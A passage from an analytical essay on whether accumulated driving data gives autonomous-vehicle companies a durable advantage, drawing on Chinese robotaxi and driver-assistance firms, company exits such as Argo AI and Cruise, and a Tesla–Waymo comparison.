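China is a useful second case because several companies there have run driverless services for years, and dozens of car brands compete on driver assistance.

Baidu has by far the most experience among the Chinese robotaxi companies, with about 87 million driverless miles by autumn 2025. Pony.ai reported about 2.4 million when it sold shares in New York a year earlier. Pony.ai was nevertheless running nearly a thousand cars by November 2025 and planned to have 3,000 by the end of 2026. WeRide had meanwhile won a permit to run fully driverless cars commercially in Abu Dhabi. If driverless miles were a strong barrier to entry, Baidu's lead should have kept Pony.ai out of the market.

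The three systems may still differ in quality. City governments in China issue the licences, and officials may prefer several operators, or a local one. So although Pony.ai's survival is good evidence that a data leader can't easily exclude a rival, it is weak evidence that the rival has caught up.

Among private cars, the largest fleet hasn't always produced the most sought-after software. By February 2025, BYD had more than 4.4 million cars on the road with some form of driver assistance. Yet a few months earlier it had launched an off-road vehicle, the Bao 8, with a driver-assistance system from Huawei. Many of BYD's cars had only simple features and may have sent back few useful recordings, so the example is stronger evidence against the value of a large fleet than against the value of good data. BYD may also have wanted Huawei's name to attract buyers.

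Great Wall Motor's affiliate Haomo developed driver assistance for Great Wall's cars and could learn from their driving data. But Great Wall turned to DeepRoute, a start-up founded in 2019, for city driving, and invested $100 million in it in 2024. Haomo told its staff to stop work in November 2025. Access to a big carmaker's fleet didn't prevent Haomo from losing work to a newer supplier with better software.

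The Chinese market is less open than the number of brands suggests. Huawei and Momenta make most of the city driver-assistance systems that outside suppliers sell to Chinese carmakers. This concentration might be the start of a lasting data advantage, since both companies now learn from many makes of car. It could also come from the cost of development, or from carmakers copying one another's choice of supplier. Both companies entered the business without customer fleets, so a data lead can't explain how they first got ahead.

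Tesla released city driving features in China in February 2025, and owners soon complained that their cars strayed into bus lanes and made other mistakes. Chinese law kept Tesla from training on its Chinese recordings abroad, so it was competing without much of its most relevant data. The complaints may support the view that local data matters, but they don't show what Tesla could do with its full archive.

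### Why companies gave up

If data were the main barrier, companies that left should have been short of it. They mostly gave other reasons:

| Company | What happened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Lyft | Sold its self-driving unit to Toyota in 2021 | Lower costs and an earlier profit |
| Ford and Volkswagen | Closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022 | Ford said profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off |
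| General Motors | Stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024 | The time and money needed to grow, and stronger competition |

Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, added that "we won't necessarily have to create that technology ourselves". He expected Ford to be able to buy it, which makes sense only if someone will sell it on reasonable terms. Volkswagen's choice of Wayve suggests he may have been right, at least for driver assistance.

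These statements are weak evidence about data. A company hundreds of millions of miles behind would probably also describe its problem as one of time and money, since driving those miles takes both. Executives also have reasons to blame the market rather than their own engineers. Before its crash in 2023, Cruise had permits, driverless cars and a wealthy parent, so it had enough data to start a service, though it is harder to say whether it had enough to run one safely.

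Even Waymo, the leader, set aside most of its work on self-driving trucks in 2023 to concentrate on robotaxis. In 2025 Aurora, founded eight years after the Google project that became Waymo, began hauling freight in Texas without a driver. Waymo's lead in driverless miles on city streets did not secure it a lasting position in trucking once it stopped investing there.

### Observations that separate the views

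Some of these events fit every view, so they shouldn't change anyone's mind. Others are more useful:

| Observation | Total miles are a moat | Driverless miles are a moat | Neither is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo launched years before Tesla | Strongly against | Fits | Fits |
| Waymo drives seven times as many driverless miles a week | Against | Fits | Fits, given its early start |
| Tesla's driverless mileage is growing very fast | Fits | Slightly against | Fits |
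| Pony.ai grew despite Baidu's huge lead | Says little | Against | Fits |
| Great Wall chose DeepRoute over Haomo | Against | Says nothing | Fits |
| Many developers gave up | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The claim about total mileage has held up worst. The claim about driverless miles has held up better, mainly because no other company has yet run a service as large and as safe as Waymo's. But Waymo also started first and has raised more money than almost any other company, and either advantage would produce much the same result.

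The third view, in the last column, fits all the evidence partly because it predicts so little. An investor who believes it should say in advance what would prove it wrong. For example, if Tesla, Zoox and Baidu all ran thousands of driverless cars for three years and still had twice Waymo's injury rate on similar streets, it would be hard to keep claiming that Waymo's experience gave it no lasting advantage.

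### A market too young to settle the question

Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025, while Uber alone handled more than 11 billion trips in 2024, about 750 times as many. The robotaxi market is still so small that a company can lead it without having faced most of the competition it will eventually meet.

Early leaders in technology often lose. Nokia sold more than 40 percent of the world's smartphones in 2008, the year after the first iPhone, and agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft in 2013. Its market share alone would have made it look safe in 2008. Current competition can also be misleading, because several firms may be competing only while investors pay for their losses. When that money runs out, the market could shrink to one or two firms very quickly. Observers might then credit the survivors' data, even if those firms survived only because their owners were willing to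 fund losses the longest.

The comparison between Tesla and Waymo should become much more informative in 2027. Tesla would need to drive 16 million miles for researchers to detect a large difference in injury crashes. At its best weekly rate up to mid-October, that would take about 29 weeks, and it should take less with more Cybercabs in service. The comparison will be useful only if Tesla keeps publishing its driverless miles separately and researchers compare the two companies in the same cities.
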